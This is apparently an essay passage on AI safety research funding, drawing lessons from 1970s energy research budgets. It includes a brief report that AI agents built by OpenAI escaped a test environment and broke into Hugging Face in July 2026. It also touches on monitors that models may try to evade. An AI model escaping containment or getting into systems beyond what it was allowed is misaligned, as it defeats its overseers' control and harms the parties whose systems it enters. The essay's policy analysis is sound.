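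Private investors found some of the results promising enough to fund, but their money doesn't measure how much ARPA-E added. Some of the companies would have found backers anyway, and a company can raise a lot of money without ever selling a useful product. The National Academies had also recommended creating ARPA-E in 2005, so its review of the agency was a review of its own proposal.

ARPA-E has probably lasted partly because it spreads small grants over many subjects. It has no billion-dollar plant that could fail in public, and the value of its work doesn't depend on the price of any single fuel. But it accounts for only about 6 percent of the 2026 money for the four applied programmes, so its survival does little to stabilise funding for the rest. Congress cut its budget from $460 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. The administration requested $200 million for 2027, with which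 ARPA-E planned to continue its existing projects, hold one open competition for new ideas and start at most two more on specific subjects.

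## What does the episode suggest for AI safety budgets raised in public alarm?

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in alarmed legislators about AI much as the embargo had alarmed them about oil. It also drew attention to AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and limit the harm they could do. Most of the new money announced for this research comes from philanthropy. The British government has promised a smaller sum, and the American centre that tests AI models still has about $10 million a year.

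### Who pays for AI safety research?

AI safety was a tiny field until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. In March 2025, Fox estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the whole world, including companies, probably spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, the part of the field concerned with making AI do what people intend. This was a rough upper limit, and he warned that public data were scarce.

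One funder now commits more than that by itself. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The expected rise from 2024 to 2026 is about sixfold, whereas federal energy research funding little more than doubled between fiscal 1974 and 1976, before adjusting for inflation.

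The break-in probably explains only part of the increase, because Coefficient Giving had already doubled its commitments the year before and was expecting much more money from people who had grown rich from AI. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the AI company Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety.

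Company spending is the largest gap in the figures. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company's safety research will continue in-house. Without comparable figures from the companies, outsiders can't tell whether they spent more on safety after July.

Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff before the latest increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing concern after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The money was part of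 a package for AI safety and British technology firms, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put at more than £700 million.

### The American centre for AI standards

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

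Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger centre, has estimated what the centre's assigned work would cost. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes what legislators proposed in June.

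| Annual amount | What it would pay for or who proposed it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most the centre could receive from its 2026 appropriation |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half the loan |
| $20 million | House committee bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
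| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the assigned work |
| About $89 million | The British institute's £66 million, at October 2026 exchange rates |
| $100 million | Amendment that its sponsor withdrew |

The House bill would only authorise the $20 million, so Congress would still have to appropriate it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored both the bill and the $100 million amendment, called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. The request and the bill both came before the break-in, so neither is evidence of how much Congress will spend on AI safety now that it is alarmed.

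The centre has been unstable for other reasons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of its parent institute was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing assessments of AI models in June.

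Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

Congress has shown more interest since July. Members began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November, though a caucus has no money to give out. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its founders cited the Hugging Face break-in.

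### The case for taking the money now

Supporters of rapid growth argue that the realistic alternative to a surge is a small budget, not a large and steady one. In their view, a legislature that ignores a problem in quiet years won't fund it generously just because researchers have been patient. In July, Transformer quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expected little to happen until "some scary thing happens". He thought there might then suddenly be great interest in building up the American centre.

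Delay can also make the problem harder to solve. Fox argued that while the public paid little attention, AI companies had a reason to make themselves hard to regulate by becoming important to the economy and national security. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and the Hugging Face break-in came 16 months later. He advised governments to raise research funding before that moment, since research is cheaper and less divisive than regulation. He calculated that 11 countries could increase world spending on alignment almost tenfold by contributing 1 percent of their public research budgets.

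The 1970s surge in energy research offers some good examples of what a temporary budget increase can achieve. It paid for the refrigerator compressor, the electronic ballast, the solar module tests and the first systematic survey of the eastern gas shales, and it created a solar laboratory that still exists. Even after the cuts, energy research kept more money than it had before the embargo. In the simple calculation comparing a steady budget with a spike, the spike wasted money but still produced more than a permanently low budget.

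The argument is stronger if dangerous AI systems may arrive soon, because a gradual expansion that takes ten years to reach full strength could miss the period when safety research matters most.

### The case for building slowly

Advocates of slower growth answer that alarm affects what a government buys as well as how much it spends. Politicians want to show quickly that they have acted, so they prefer large, named programmes. Carter, for example, asked for $88 billion for synthetic fuels before anyone in the United States had built a commercial-scale plant.

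There are already signs of this with AI. In August the president of the University of Arizona used the break-in to argue for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research. *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (Washington Examiner, 2026) sets out his proposal to give the programme the $1.2 billion requested for 2027 and at least $3 billion a year after that. He chairs an advisory subcommittee on the programme and promised that security would be built in from the start. But the programme's main purpose is to speed up science, and its budget request was about 44 times the one for the centre that tests AI models.

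The government was promoting AI for science before the alarm could have changed its budget. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a White House pledge in July, when total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The op-ed is therefore evidence that people will present an existing project as a response to a new fear, but not that the fear has changed any funding.

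The British package also gives the claim some support. The Treasury listed £415 million under AI security, of which the AI Security Institute would receive less than a third. Most of the rest would go to new ventures, including a biosecurity laboratory, a "cyber shield" and a centre for finding software weaknesses. These may all be useful, but they are easier to announce than several more years of research on detecting concealed behaviour in AI models.

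Rapid growth also needs people to do the work. When gas prices raised the rewards for clean electricity research, inventors already in the field accounted for most of the expected extra patents. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A funder in a hurry may give too much to the few organisations it already knows, or pay them to grow faster than they can train staff.

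AI safety funding raised in public alarm may not last, and its loss could strand the people it attracted, as happened to many young scientists after the National Institutes of Health's budget doubled. If AI safety groups warn of a disaster that doesn't come when expected, they could lose their credibility along with their grants.

The energy record supports the critics' objections to how governments spend a surge more than it supports their case for refusing one. The compressor and the ballast did not require a synthetic fuels programme, but both got money from budgets that the crisis had enlarged. A funder can accept a sudden increase without spending it on one huge project. The decision is harder when the money is tied to such a project or replaces a smaller, steadier source, and turning it down may then be sensible.

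### Will AI have its own fall in oil prices?

Few writers compare AI safety directly with energy research in the 1970s. An essay in Resources draws lessons for AI from energy and climate policy, but it covers regulation, local support and help for displaced workers, not research budgets. The parallels with oil prices, synthetic fuel plants and the Reagan cuts are inferences from the energy record.

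The biggest difference between the oil crisis and AI is that oil became cheap, so expensive substitutes lost most of their purpose and cutting research on them was at least understandable. AI has no market price that would show the danger had passed. AI systems may become easier to control as they improve, but they may also do more harm when control fails. A cut in AI safety funding could therefore come just as the need was growing.

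Public alarm doesn't closely follow the size of a risk, though. Worry about energy rose and fell several times in the 1970s while dependence on imports kept growing. Concern about AI could fade in the same way, as Downs's issue-attention cycle describes, even if AI becomes more dangerous, because people get used to bad news and other problems compete for attention. New incidents could also bring the alarm back, as the Iranian revolution did for oil.

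The price of AI shares is philanthropy's closest equivalent to the oil price. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on donors whose money rises and falls with those companies' value. Redwood Research, one of two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

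An advantage of this dependence on AI fortunes is that they are largest when investors expect rapid progress, which is also when safety research is likely to matter most. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, losing some donations would do less harm. By contrast, the government would have paid the most for price guarantees on synthetic fuel when the country needed the fuel least.

But shares can fall for reasons unrelated to risk, such as higher interest rates. In October Olson estimated that Anthropic's 5 percent fund would be worth $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. At the actual listing price, it was worth $75 billion. Planners who treat such sums as a budget would repeat a mistake that Landsberg saw in the synthetic fuels plan, which officials sized by expected tax revenue rather than by the cost of the work.

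### Is there time for the research to pay off?

Energy research usually took decades to produce commercial results. Mitchell Energy made shale gas profitable about 22 years after the federal shale project began, and solar modules reached the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's price target about 25 years late. On that timescale, a funder had time to train students, try several approaches and wait for results.

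AI safety researchers may have much less time. As the essay in Resources points out, the greatest risks of climate change lie decades or centuries ahead, whereas some AI experts warn of catastrophes within the next several years. A student who starts a doctorate now would finish in about 2031 or 2032. If those experts are right, funders should give far more priority to work that people already in the field can finish within months. Money promised for 2030 might arrive too late to influence the systems that pose these risks.

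They could also be wrong, as the oil price forecasters of the 1970s were. For AI, it is safer to choose a mix of projects that would still make sense if dangerous systems arrived several years earlier or later than expected.

Some safety work is useful quickly. An institute can test a model, report a weakness to its developer and see it fixed before the model's public release. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's tests of solar modules worked in much the same way, and they were useful long before solar power was cheap.

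A short timescale also changes the problem of finding people. If AI systems can do more of the research, a funder could buy computing power instead of waiting for universities to produce graduates. But someone would still have to check the results, and it is hard to trust an AI system to judge whether AI systems are safe.

### Can public money buy the people and computers?

The federal government paid for most of the large energy programmes of the 1970s and could buy most of what those programmes needed. It could bypass the big ballast manufacturers by hiring small firms. AI companies, however, control much of what safety researchers need, including experienced staff, huge computing facilities and models that outsiders cannot use.

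IFP estimated the full cost of a technical employee at the American centre to be about $350,000 a year, and thought senior researchers would need more to turn down jobs in industry. At that price, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Raising the budget to $84 million would help a great deal, but it would not by itself give the staff access to a company's unreleased models or the power to delay a release.

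The British institute shows how much access matters. It tests leading models before release and has priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on several recent models credited the institute with finding vulnerabilities but mentioned none found by the American centre. Money and close links with the rest of the government also helped. The British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding, even when the loan is counted. Transformer favours a stronger American centre and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but anyone can check its finding against the companies' reports.

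Private control of talent could limit the damage from a public funding cut. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, so they would probably continue some safety research, whereas energy companies mostly did not take over the work that Reagan's officials abandoned. But a company has much less reason to publish evidence that its own product is dangerous, so public money is hardest to replace for research that looks for such evidence.

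### What should a funder do with a sudden increase?

The 1970s cases suggest five rules. None comes from a controlled test, and some need changing for a field that moves faster and depends more on private companies.

**Funders should promise money for several years and commit it early.** The Solar Energy Research Institute lost all its university contracts in one afternoon in 1981. Three-year grants would have let many of those groups finish their work. Money that has been announced but not committed can still be taken away, as it was in 2026 when Congress redirected energy money that the Department of Energy had not yet committed. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, a funder should fund two or three years of work upfront and keep some money for surprises, but it has less reason to build an endowment for the 2040s.

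**Funders should decide what to learn before deciding how much to produce.** The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a target for barrels of oil before anyone knew what a full-sized plant would cost. The AI equivalent would be a target for the number of models tested or dollars given away. A better goal would be to find out whether a monitoring method still works when a model is trying to evade it. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, since it ranks results above moving money. Fox adds that a serious attempt at alignment would be informative even if it failed, because governments would then know not to rely on a technical solution. The rule is more important for AI because it is uncertain which methods work.

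**Funders should start with many small projects.** The three building technologies that produced most of the Department of Energy's measured economic gains cost it less than a twentieth as much as two solvent refining plants that it never built. Small grants for ideas and teams suit AI safety too, because nobody in either field can reliably pick the winners in advance. Equipment is an exception, because some experiments need a very large model that small grants can't buy. Funders could share the cost of computing instead. In June a House committee voted 29 to 0 to make permanent a pilot scheme that gives university researchers access to computing.

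**AI safety programmes should publish their results while they still have funding.** Department of Energy reports on the eastern shales helped Range Resources develop the Marcellus Shale long after the project had closed. The American AI centre stopped publishing its model assessments while its staff were still doing them. It may need to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could publish its methods and general findings. Publishing is inexpensive and useful on almost any timescale, and if funding is cut, another laboratory can continue from the written record.

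**Another institution should be ready to take the staff before a cut.** The Gas Research Institute kept research on gas from coal seams going for 14 years after the Department of Energy dropped it, because the institute's money did not come from the annual federal budget. AI safety researchers who lost public funding would have little trouble finding work, but many would probably join the companies they had been examining, and the public would lose independent critics. The new institution's money should therefore come from neither the government nor the AI companies. IFP supports a bill to create a nonprofit foundation that could pay for fellowships and partnerships at the American centre's parent institute. Industry could donate to the foundation, so it would need firm rules on who chooses the work. Donors with AI shares could sell some now and set the cash aside for the years after a crash.
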